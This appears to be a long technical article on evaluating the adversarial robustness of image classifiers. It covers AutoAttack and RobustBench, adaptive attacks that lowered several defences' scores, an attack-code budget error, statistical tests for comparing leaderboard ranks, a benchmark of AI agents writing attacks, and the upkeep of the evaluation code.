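Even the standard cross-entropy loss isn't fully consistent. Suppose a model has three classes and an image belongs to the first class. One altered version of the image gets probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the model is still right, and the loss is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$. Another version gets 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only $-\ln 0.45 = 0.80$. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first version, even though only the second fools the model. The difference between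 the highest wrong logit and the correct one doesn't have this problem, because it is negative for the first version (−0.29) and positive for the second (0.20).

The mismatch matters most for defences that do more than pick the class with the highest score. If a defence also has a detector, an attack that adds separate loss terms for the classifier and the detector can produce a compromise that fools neither. Tramèr and colleagues often avoided this by choosing an ordinary image from another class and altering the attacked image until its features inside the network matched those of the ordinary image. A detector that relies on those features is then unlikely to reject the altered image.

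The recommended approach is to start with plain gradient descent and add complications only when it fails, because problems with a simple attack are easier to diagnose. After each failure, the evaluator revises the loss or the search and tries again.

### Checking the budget

The finished attack must obey the same limits as any other. AutoAttack prints the largest pixel change at the end of every run. In the README example by Croce and colleagues, this is 0.03137, or 8/255, and the log also shows that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An attack written for one model has no such check unless its author adds one.

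Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, recommend checking an attack's results with a separate program. The attack saves its final images to disk, and the second program, which shares no code with the attack, loads them and runs them through the original defence. It should also load the untouched test images and measure the largest difference between them and the saved images. Zhang and colleagues adopted this practice after their own error, described below.

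### How far scores fall on different kinds of model

Stronger attacks have barely changed the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. In late 2020, RobustBench had notes on five CIFAR-10 entries whose authors had found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did. The differences were 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to six of the 10,000 test images. Gowal and colleagues trained four of the five networks. Their attacks were not fully adaptive, since a conventional network has no special component to target, but they show roughly how much further a more thorough search can lower the measured accuracy.

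Models with added components have lost more:

| Model | Unusual component | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, extra images | None | 65.88% | 65.87% | 0.01 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, extra images | None | 62.80% | 62.76% | 0.04 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | None | 57.20% | 57.14% | 0.06 |
| MixedNUTS | A second network | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |
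| MeanSparse on the network by Bartoldson and colleagues | Layers that remove small variations | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse on the network by Peng and colleagues | The same | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| Stable neural ODE | A block that solves a differential equation | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Layers that keep only the largest values | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

The AutoAttack figures for MeanSparse are those its authors published. The re-tested models aren't a fair sample, because people are more likely to attack a model that looks suspicious. But conventional networks have had plenty of attention too, including several years of public attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, so an error of several points in a conventional network's score would be surprising.

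MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry, combines the outputs of two networks to get high clean accuracy while losing little robustness. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, compared with 93.68% for the leader. The correction seems to have been 0.37 points, small for practical purposes but several times larger than the corrections for the conventional networks.

The entry that lost seven points to a transfer attack is the stable neural ODE. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang et al., 2021) describes its extra block, which takes the features an ordinary network computes and lets them change over time according to a differential equation. Training shapes the equation so that nearby starting points settle at the same stable point. An image and a slightly altered copy should then end up with the same features and get the same label.

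With a single feature $z$ and a stable point $z^*$, the simplest equation of this kind is $dz/dt = -\lambda(z-z^*)$. After time $T$, its solution is

$$z(T) = z^* + e^{-\lambda T}\big(z(0)-z^*\big).$$

If $\lambda T$ is 10, the block shrinks both the gradient and any difference between two starting values by a factor of about 22,000. APGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this wouldn't matter if every direction shrank equally. But with many features, some directions can shrink far more than others, and rounding errors may be larger than the gradient that remains in those directions. Even then, an attack succeeds if it pushes the features far enough to settle at a stable point belonging to another class.

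This may explain why the transfer attack did better than AutoAttack. It created its images using the underlying network by Rebuffi and colleagues, which has no block to distort the gradient, and many of those images also fooled the complete model. The entry's extra-data mark suggests that the underlying network was the one trained with additional real images, which scores 66.56%. If so, the model with the block is about two points less robust than the network without it, although its AutoAttack score was almost five points higher.

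### MeanSparse, from record to below its base

Amini and colleagues claimed larger gains for MeanSparse than its models turned out to have. Besides the 75.28% for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, they reported a rise from 71.07% to 72.08% for the one by Peng and colleagues. They also ran their own adaptive attack, and MeanSparse still showed a gain under it.

The layers that the method inserts obstruct gradients. Suppose a value has an average of 0.20 and the layer replaces everything within 0.10 of that average with the average itself. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Raising it to 0.29 still gives 0.20, so the gradient at this point is zero. At 0.31 the value is outside the range, and the layer leaves it unchanged. A large enough change therefore gets past the layer, but the gradient doesn't show which direction to change the value in. Other values in the network still pass gradients,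 so the attack can still make progress, though it may fail on some images.

The README by Croce and colleagues lists six MeanSparse models, and every one scores below the network it modifies. The largest gap is 2.13 points, for the network by Peng and colleagues. The smallest is on ImageNet, where a modified ConvNeXt-L scores 58.22% and the original 58.48%, a difference of 13 images out of 5,000. Clean accuracy is also lower for all six, by 0.03 to 0.12 points.

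The README doesn't name the attack behind these scores or who ran it, but two attacks would be natural to try. An evaluator could run the modified network forward unchanged and treat each inserted layer as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, which is BPDA with $g(x)=x$. Or the evaluator could attack the original network and transfer the resulting images to the modified one.

The transfer attack tests the claim directly. AutoAttack fools the original network by Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. The modified network's score of 75.28% means that AutoAttack fools it on only 2,472. For that gain to be real, the inserted layers must protect at least 157 of the images that the original gets wrong under attack, and no other allowed change to those images may fool the modified network. Since the layers hardly affect ordinary predictions, many of the original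 network's adversarial examples would probably still fool the modified one.

The comparison with the original scores isn't perfectly fair, because the modified networks may have faced a harder attack, which might lower the originals' scores too. Judging by the conventional networks in the table, though, it would lower them by only a few hundredths of a point, much less than any of the six gaps. MeanSparse therefore appears to add no robustness, and the adaptive attack in its paper was probably too weak, as were most of the original attacks on the thirteen defences in 2020.

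### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

Adaptive attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in 2024 to a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan introduced that year in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. RobustBench would not admit the defence because its output is random.

The defence makes several copies of the image and shrinks each to a different resolution, adds noise, enlarges it and adds noise again. It then feeds all the copies to one network together. Simple classifiers attached to many of the network's layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores to try to stop a few fooled layers from determining the result.

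For example, suppose three layers score an image of a cat. The first gives cat 5 and dog 1, the second gives cat 4 and dog 2, and the third, which an attack has fooled, gives cat 0 and dog 9. A plain average gives cat 3 and dog 4, so the model would wrongly answer dog. CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that its highest-scoring class has 0, giving cat 0, 0 and −9 and dog −4, −2 and 0. It then shifts each class's scores so that the highest is 0, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes a score ranked below the top one for each class. Using the second highest, cat gets 0 and dog gets −2, so the answer is cat. The released code uses more layers and takes the third highest.

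The same rule hinders gradient attacks because each class's final score comes mainly from one layer at a time, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure would have beaten RobustBench's leader by more than five points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested the defence with AutoAttack. As further evidence, they started from a blank image and let an attack change it without limit towards "cat", and cat-like features appeared. Robust networks often behave like this, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

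In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort, who had developed the defence with Lakshminarayanan, tried to reproduce the result with code that tracked the size of the changes, and couldn't. He found the reason in the attackers' code and described it in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

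The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the image it started from, but from the second round on, that image was the output of the round before. If $x^{(r)}$ is the image after round $r$, the code enforced

$$\lVert x^{(r)}-x^{(r-1)}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{which allows}\quad \lVert x^{(r)}-x^{(0)}\rVert_\infty \le r\,\varepsilon.$$

Fort measured a total change of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total could reach 160/255, or 63% of the pixel range, which is enough to turn every test image the same grey. The near-zero accuracy was therefore not evidence against the defence. The first author agreed with Fort's diagnosis on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

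The corrected paper combines a repaired attack with one that Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had developed independently. Zhang and colleagues trained the defence themselves with the official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Under AutoAttack, their CIFAR-100 model matched the original claim, but their CIFAR-10 model scored about ten points lower than claimed. They averaged every figure over ten runs because the model is randomised.

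| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers' scores, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging each gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD with transfer, random draws, a larger starting budget and 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
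| Better of the repaired PGD and APGD attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the biggest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average. The resulting images still fooled the complete defence, so CrossMax had been preventing attacks from finding adversarial examples that already existed. The APGD attack first searched within three times the perturbation budget, then within twice the budget, and finally within the budget itself, 8/255, for the last 40% of its steps. This is legitimate because only the final image has to stay within the budget, but it makes an independent check of that image essential.

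These attacks take a lot of computation. The longest APGD run used 1,000 steps with 100 random draws per step, or 100,000 gradients per image. That is about 50 times as many as standard AutoAttack computes for an image that withstands it, which may be why the test covered only 100 images. With that sample size, an accuracy near 11% has a sampling error of about three points, much smaller than the 51-point drop from the AutoAttack score.

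Two existing checks would have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random choices fixed. They also ran Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test, in which the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples.

The cat-like images turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, also produced changes that people could interpret, yet it had little robustness. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes can produce a cat-like image if the gradients are informative over large distances, but those gradients may not lead to the nearest adversarial example within 8/255.

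### Fort's claim about human perception

Fort agreed that a properly limited attack hurts the defence, but he measured more robustness than Zhang and colleagues did. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version with classifiers on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. Fort said Zhang and colleagues had used a weaker demonstration version. The results are compatible because the models and attacks differ. Fort's figure is only an upper bound, from an attack by one of the defence's designers. Even 20% is far below the original claim of 48%.

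Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. In November 2024, he showed an audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, two CIFAR-100 images that his attack had altered within the 8/255 limit. The alterations changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same wrong answers as the model. Fort argues that the attack changed what the images show, so a model that changes its answer is behaving as a person would.

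If Fort is right about many images, robust accuracy is the wrong measure, because its definition assumes that the correct label never changes within the budget. But two images are very little evidence that he is. He picked them from the successful attacks, they are only 32 pixels wide, and a short list of options makes an unlikely answer easier to choose. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial images were clearly interpretable and others weren't.

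In the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people correctly classified about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Those images came from attacks on other models, so the figure may not apply exactly here, but it suggests that attacks within the budget change the apparent class of at most a modest share of images, which can't explain why a model fails on 89% of them. The objection is stronger for models near the top of a leaderboard, because their remaining errors may include a larger share of images that people would also get wrong.

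### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks are scarce because each one takes an expert's time. Language models that can read papers and write code might reduce the time needed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents based on such models could build these attacks. The agent gets a description of a defence, usually the paper, and the defence's code. It must write a program that produces adversarial images, and the benchmark scores it by the defence's accuracy on those images.

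Carlini and colleagues searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years for defences. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that seemed to propose one. The researchers then picked out by hand 211 that had public code and differed from one another. They left out most variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one would very likely work on the rest. They spent a few hours on each paper's code and could run it for only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a course on robustness evaluation, whose authors had rewritten published methods to make them easy to analyse.

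| Agent | Course exercises broken (of 24) | Researchers' own code broken (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic | 75% | 13% |
| Best on researchers' code, using a stronger model | 54% | 21% |

The best result on real code amounts to about 11 defences out of 51. The course exercises also implement published defences, so much of the gap between the two sets probably comes from the messiness of research code rather than the difficulty of designing an attack. Some of the gap may come from the defences themselves, because the two sets don't contain exactly the same ones. The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on the real code, so exercises are a poor guide to how useful an agent would be on a leaderboard.

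The success rates could also be too high because some of the defences already had published attacks, which the language models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much at the time, because giving the agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results. They also cautioned that an agent's success doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, since they sometimes tested a simplified version or didn't use the best settings.

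These results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at writing code since then, so they are a poor estimate of what agents can do now. They do qualify the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because an agent could already carry out the whole attack on some defences without human help. Tramèr and Carlini co-wrote both papers.

Agents are attractive for a leaderboard because their successes are easy to verify. The maintainers only have to check that the images stay within the budget and that the complete model misclassifies them, without needing to understand the agent's method. An agent's failure is much harder to interpret. With a success rate of 21% on a set of mostly unusual defences, a failed attempt is almost no evidence of whether the model is robust. A leaderboard that counted it as a passed adaptive test would repeat the mistake made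 with the thirteen defences.

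## Deciding whether one entry is better than another

Even if AutoAttack and every later attack measured robustness accurately, a model may rank above the next one because the test images happened to suit it, because one training run went well, or because it was trained on more data. Most neighbouring entries on RobustBench are close enough for any of these to decide the order.

### Sampling error

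The 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 are a sample of all the similar photographs a model might face, and another 10,000 would give a slightly different score. If a model withstands attack on a share $p$ of all such photographs, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The leader's score of 73.71% has a standard error of 0.44 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 72.8% to 74.6%. The ImageNet track uses 5,000 images, so the standard error of its top score, 59.68%, is 0.69 points.

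The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two scores. Near the top of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ track this is about 0.63 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 1.2 points. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, only one of the 49 gaps between neighbours in the top 50 is too large to explain by chance, the 1.51 points between second and third place. By the same calculation, the model in 38th place is indistinguishable from the one in 52nd.

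### Comparing the models image by image

This calculation is usually too cautious, because the models were tested on the same images. An unusually hard set of images lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels when you subtract one from the other.

A paired test takes this into account. Images on which both models withstand the attacks, or both fail, don't help to decide which model is better. Only the others matter. Let $b$ be the number of images on which only the first model withstands the attacks, and $c$ the number on which only the second does. If the models are equally robust, each of these $b+c$ images is like a coin toss, and the difference $b-c$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. McNemar's test therefore computes

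$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treats a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as unlikely to be chance, at the usual 5% level.

The networks by Peng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues rank fourth and fifth on CIFAR-10, and withstand the attacks on 7,107 and 7,069 images respectively. RobustBench publishes only these totals, so the counts below are invented, but both columns add up to the real scores.

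| | Invented case 1 | Invented case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks withstand the attacks | 6,938 | 6,588 |
| Only Peng and colleagues' network does | 169 | 519 |
| Only Wang and colleagues' network does | 131 | 481 |
| Neither does | 2,762 | 2,412 |
| $z$ | 2.19 | 1.20 |
| Chance of a gap this large between equally robust networks | 3% | 23% |

The lead is 38 images in both cases, but it is statistically significant only in the first. A lead of that size is significant only if the two networks differ on fewer than about 375 images. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on around 4,100.

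Occasionally the totals alone are enough to judge a lead. On ImageNet, according to the README by Croce and colleagues, the first model leads the second by 0.12 points, or six images. A lead of six is significant only if the first model succeeds on every image where the second does. That is hardly credible for two separately trained networks, so we can learn almost nothing from the order of the top two.

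To allow paired tests, a leaderboard would have to publish a row for every test image, recording whether the model classified the unaltered image correctly and whether it withstood each attack, including any later attack that lowered the best known accuracy. One yes-or-no result for each of 10,000 images takes up 1,250 bytes. Without such a file, anyone who wants the comparison has to rerun AutoAttack on both models, which is possible only if their weights are available. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to run it on a WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than the top-ranked networks.

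Rerunning AutoAttack on the same model gives nearly the same score. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of the score was never above 0.018 points.

### Training the same method again

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, whereas papers usually make claims about training methods. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so a second run of the same method produces a different network with a different score.

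Published measurements of how much results vary with the random seed differ. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs each of plain adversarial training and an improved version, using a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Under 100-step PGD, plain training averaged 52.6% accuracy and the improved version 54.91%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points, so the gap is far too large for random seeds to explain. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also repeats training five times, tests with AutoAttack among other attacks, and describes the accuracies as "fairly robust to network initialization".

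Other results were less stable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found spreads of 0.37 to 0.89 points in AutoAttack scores over three runs of a WideResNet-28-10, excluding methods that collapsed to zero robustness. These were fast training methods that attack each image in a single step, and they may be less stable than the usual kind. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, but for attackers who change only a few pixels.

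Three runs are also so few that the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. None of these experiments involved networks as large as the current leaders, and few researchers could afford to train a network that size five times.

Submitting only the best run biases the score upward. Suppose a team trains twenty networks by equally good methods, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the team submits the highest. That score will be about 0.34 points above the average of the twenty, a difference nearly as large as the gap between fourth and fifth place.

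### Choosing when to stop

During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and later choose one to publish. For ordinary networks, the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this does not hold for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD soon after the first cut in the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update). Robust accuracy then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

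A training choice that adds eight points can easily be mistaken for a better method. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% against the same kind of attack, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues matched that result by stopping plain adversarial training early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could account for the gains of virtually all recent methods over plain adversarial training.

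Stopping training early does produce a more robust network, but choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images gives an entry an unfair advantage. Rice and colleagues say the TRADES checkpoint was chosen this way. The advantage seems to be small. In one of their experiments, the checkpoint chosen on the test set scored 53.3%, and the one chosen on separate validation images scored 53.1%.

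Researchers usually take validation images out of the training set, which leaves fewer images for training and can lower robust accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes a method that uses validation images to guide training. Setting aside 8,000 of them instead of 1,000 lowered robust accuracy from 55.83% to 54.58%. Under a different attack, robust accuracy varied by up to 0.35 points depending on which images were set aside.

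The problem may matter less for recent top-ranked entries. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint came at the end of training when they used 20 million generated images, but before the 90th of 400 passes over the data when they used none.

### Years of reusing the same test images

Researchers have reported results on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009. Even if no team tunes its settings on these images, researchers keep the ideas that score well on them and drop the others, so methods could gradually become fitted to this test set.

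Reusing the same test set seems not to have inflated the accuracy of ordinary classifiers much. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images, following the original process as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of models, but the newer models lost less than the older ones. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the longest period of selection on the original test set.

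The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found that each point of accuracy gained on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new ones. For ImageNet, the figure was 1.1 points. The paper attributes the overall drop in accuracy to small differences in how people labelled the images.

There is less evidence for robust models. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on models in their collection using CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new images, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new ones. This is reassuring about large differences, but it can't show whether half a point of progress at the top is real, because the new set is small and the correlation is across models that range from weak to strong. The comparison also dates from 2021, so it doesn't include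 any of the current leaders.

### Unequal conditions

Someone who only wants to download a robust model can ignore how its makers trained it. A researcher who wants to know which training method works better can't, and RobustBench's rankings mix very different conditions. Some entries have identical scores:

| Track and ranks | Robust accuracy | Higher-listed entry | Lower-listed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
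| CIFAR-10, 16 and 17 | 64.20% | Network with a differential-equation block, extra real images | WideResNet-70-16, 1 million generated images |
| CIFAR-10, 47 and 48 | 57.14% | WideResNet-70-16, no added images | Compressed WideResNet-28-10, extra real images |
| CIFAR-10, 49 and 50 | 57.09% | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | PreActResNet-18, 1 million generated images |
| CIFAR-100, 16 and 17 | 31.91% | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide |

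In the third pair, for example, the lower-listed network is about a quarter the size of the other but was trained on a million more images, so the tie doesn't show which team's training method is better.

Entries from the same paper show roughly how much network size and training data affect scores. Rebuffi and colleagues trained four networks with one million generated images each. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, scored 56.66% and the largest, a WideResNet-106-16, scored 64.58%. Cui and colleagues' method scored 57.09% on a WideResNet-34-10 without added images, and 67.73% on the somewhat smaller WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated ones. These differences of about 8 and 11 points are much larger than most improvements claimed for new methods. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training computation also matters, but RobustBench has no column for it.

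Some entries are ensembles of several networks, such as MixedNUTS, which is in sixth place on CIFAR-10, and an older entry that combines three ResNet-50 networks. A single network trained with a better method could rank below an ensemble only because the ensemble uses more computation for each image.

The seven CIFAR-10 entries with a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255 have a smaller advantage, roughly 0.4 points. This estimate comes from the TRADES entry, which loses about 32 points between no attack and a budget of 0.031, or roughly four points for each 1/255, and 0.031 is about 0.1/255 less than 8/255. The difference matters in the middle of the table, where the entries from 63rd to 68th place are within 0.71 points of one another and four of the six use the smaller budget. Subtracting 0.4 points from those four would move the highest of them from 63rd to 65th.

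Two entries may also have been tested with different attacks. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench ranks a network by Cui and colleagues 0.41 points above one by Wang and colleagues, but the lower network's best known accuracy comes from an additional attack called MALT, and the table gives no MALT result for the higher network. Under AutoAttack alone, the gap is 0.35 points.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

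The two CIFAR-10 entries tied at 64.20% have clean accuracies of 93.73% and 88.54%, so for most purposes they aren't equally good. A comparison of methods should include how much accuracy each loses on unaltered images. *VanillaBench*, by Niklas Bunzel, measures this for 186 RobustBench models on four tracks by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary ("vanilla") model from that of the robust one.

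The answer depends heavily on which ordinary model serves as the baseline. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Track | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
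| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.50% accuracy, and comparing each robust model with the best ordinary one from its own year instead barely changes the result. But the top ordinary models often have a different architecture from the robust ones, and some were trained on very large external image datasets. The 12.01-point gap therefore includes accuracy lost to a weaker architecture as well as to adversarial training. Comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture removes most of the architecture effect, so 7.59 points is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The larger figure is still the relevant one for a company deciding between a robust model and the best ordinary model it could get.

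Of the 184 matched models, 94 are matched only approximately, using a "proxy", a related architecture with a published ordinary accuracy. For WideResNet-70-16, the proxy is WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34% on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the 96.0% of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which is itself much smaller than WideResNet-70-16. The proxy therefore probably understates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust. With this proxy, one robust model on the $\ell_2$ track even appears 0.40 points *more* accurate than its ordinary counterpart, whereas every exactly matched robust model on that track loses at least 0.84 points.

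The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain a mistake. *VanillaBench* lists a modified WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average gap of 17.47 points is therefore too high, and the 13.96 points from exact matches is more believable, although it is based on only ten models.

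Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The median clean accuracy of the ten best ordinary CIFAR-10 models is 99.44% in the captions and 99.28% in the table. With the table's median, RobustBench's leader makes about nine times as many mistakes on unaltered images as those models do, rather than eleven times as many.

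### A rule for reading a difference in rank

A higher rank supports the claim that one training method is better than another if the two entries share an architecture, training images, computation, budget and set of attacks, and the gap is larger than sampling and retraining would produce by chance. The higher entry's clean accuracy should be no lower, or the claim should mention the loss. With one network per method and no results for individual images, the gap should be at least about two points on CIFAR-10 and two and a half on ImageNet. These thresholds assume that scores vary by about 0.6 points between training runs, which is towards the upper end of the measured values. A smaller gap could be enough with several runs of each method and a paired test.

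Few neighbouring entries come close to this standard. The ninth and tenth on CIFAR-10, by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are among the better matched. Both are WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with 20 million generated images and the full budget of 8/255. Cui and colleagues lead by 0.42 points in robust accuracy, or 42 images, but trail by 0.28 points in clean accuracy. They also lead by a similar margin on CIFAR-100, where both used 50 million generated images, which makes a real advantage somewhat more likely. Still, a lead of 42 images with one listed network per method is too little to establish that their method is better.

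## Keeping the attack code and the leaderboard working when their authors move on

Comparing a 2024 entry with one from 2020 makes sense only if the same attack code, run the same way, produced both scores. Somebody has to keep that code running as the software it depends on changes. A small group of researchers, mostly at universities, has done this for AutoAttack and RobustBench.

### The record up to July 2026

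Ecosyste.ms keeps copies of both projects' repository records, with figures from August and September 2025. The other dates below come from the README by Croce and colleagues and, for the last row, from *VanillaBench*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | AutoAttack's repository opens |
| October 2020 | RobustBench becomes public, and the developers update its tables and AutoAttack's own tables side by side |
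| September 2021 | They stop updating AutoAttack's CIFAR tables and direct readers to RobustBench |
| November 2021 | RobustBench version 1.0 |
| May 2022 | Latest item in the news section of RobustBench's README |
| September 2022 | RobustBench version 1.1 |
| 16 May 2024 | Last recorded change to AutoAttack's repository |
| 9 March 2025 | First RobustBench package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software |
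| 31 March 2025 | Last recorded change to RobustBench's repository |
| 11 April 2025 | RobustBench 1.1.1 on PyPI |
| July 2026 | No CIFAR-10 entry dated later than 2024 |

These dates don't show that anyone has abandoned either project. The README's news section stops in May 2022, but the maintainers kept adding models for more than two years after that, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence of inactivity. The owners had not made either repository read-only by archiving it. The README for RobustBench's website invites contributions and contains no notice of closure. An attack suite that is supposed to stay fixed may also go a long time without changes because it works.

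There is some reason for concern about AutoAttack's upkeep. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated rating of open-source projects, gave it 0 out of 10 for maintenance in August 2025 because it found no code changes or issue activity in the previous 90 days. GitHub listed 22 open issues at the time, a count that includes unmerged code changes. Some of the 22 may be old requests to add models to tables that no longer accept them, so the count is a poor measure of how many real faults remain unfixed.

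RobustBench had only six open issues at the end of August 2025. Researchers submit new models and stronger evaluations by opening an issue, so at most six submissions could have been waiting there, not counting private emails and requests closed without action. The lack of newer entries before then was therefore probably due more to few submissions than to a large backlog. One likely reason for the few submissions is the cost of training a competitive model. Too few submissions can still leave the board behind the field, as with the result that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025.

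### What breaks without any change to the attack

Hosted files are a weak point. The README by Croce and colleagues warns that the software may fail to download models from Google Drive, and tells users to install the latest code from GitHub instead. Automatic downloads may not work in version 1.0, the 2021 release it calls "stable". If a model's weights disappear altogether, its score stays on the board but nobody can test the model against a better attack.

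According to the README, ImageNet results, even clean accuracy, may vary slightly with the version of packages such as torchvision, which prepares the images. In the README's tables, the undefended ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% in the adversarial track and 76.72% in the corruption track, a difference of ten images out of 5,000. Different package versions could explain this, or the two tracks may have prepared the images differently. Either way, the difference is larger than the six-image gap between the top two models on the adversarial ImageNet track.

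It can also be hard to tell which code produced a score. Ecosyste.ms records no numbered versions of AutoAttack, and the standard installation command fetches whatever is in the repository that day. No version number therefore separates scores from before and after the change to targeted attacks in August 2020. Scorecard found that AutoAttack's main branch had no protection against direct changes, so a mistaken edit could reach every new user at once. Anyone who reports a score can avoid the ambiguity by giving the commit hash, the identifier Git assigns to each saved state of the code. The hash of the commit Scorecard examined in August 2025 begins with a392200.

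RobustBench's version numbers are not fully consistent between its repository and PyPI. The repository's last recorded version label is "v1.1.1-test", from March 2023, whereas version 1.1.1 on PyPI dates from April 2025. A paper that cites only "RobustBench 1.1.1" could leave readers unsure which code it used.

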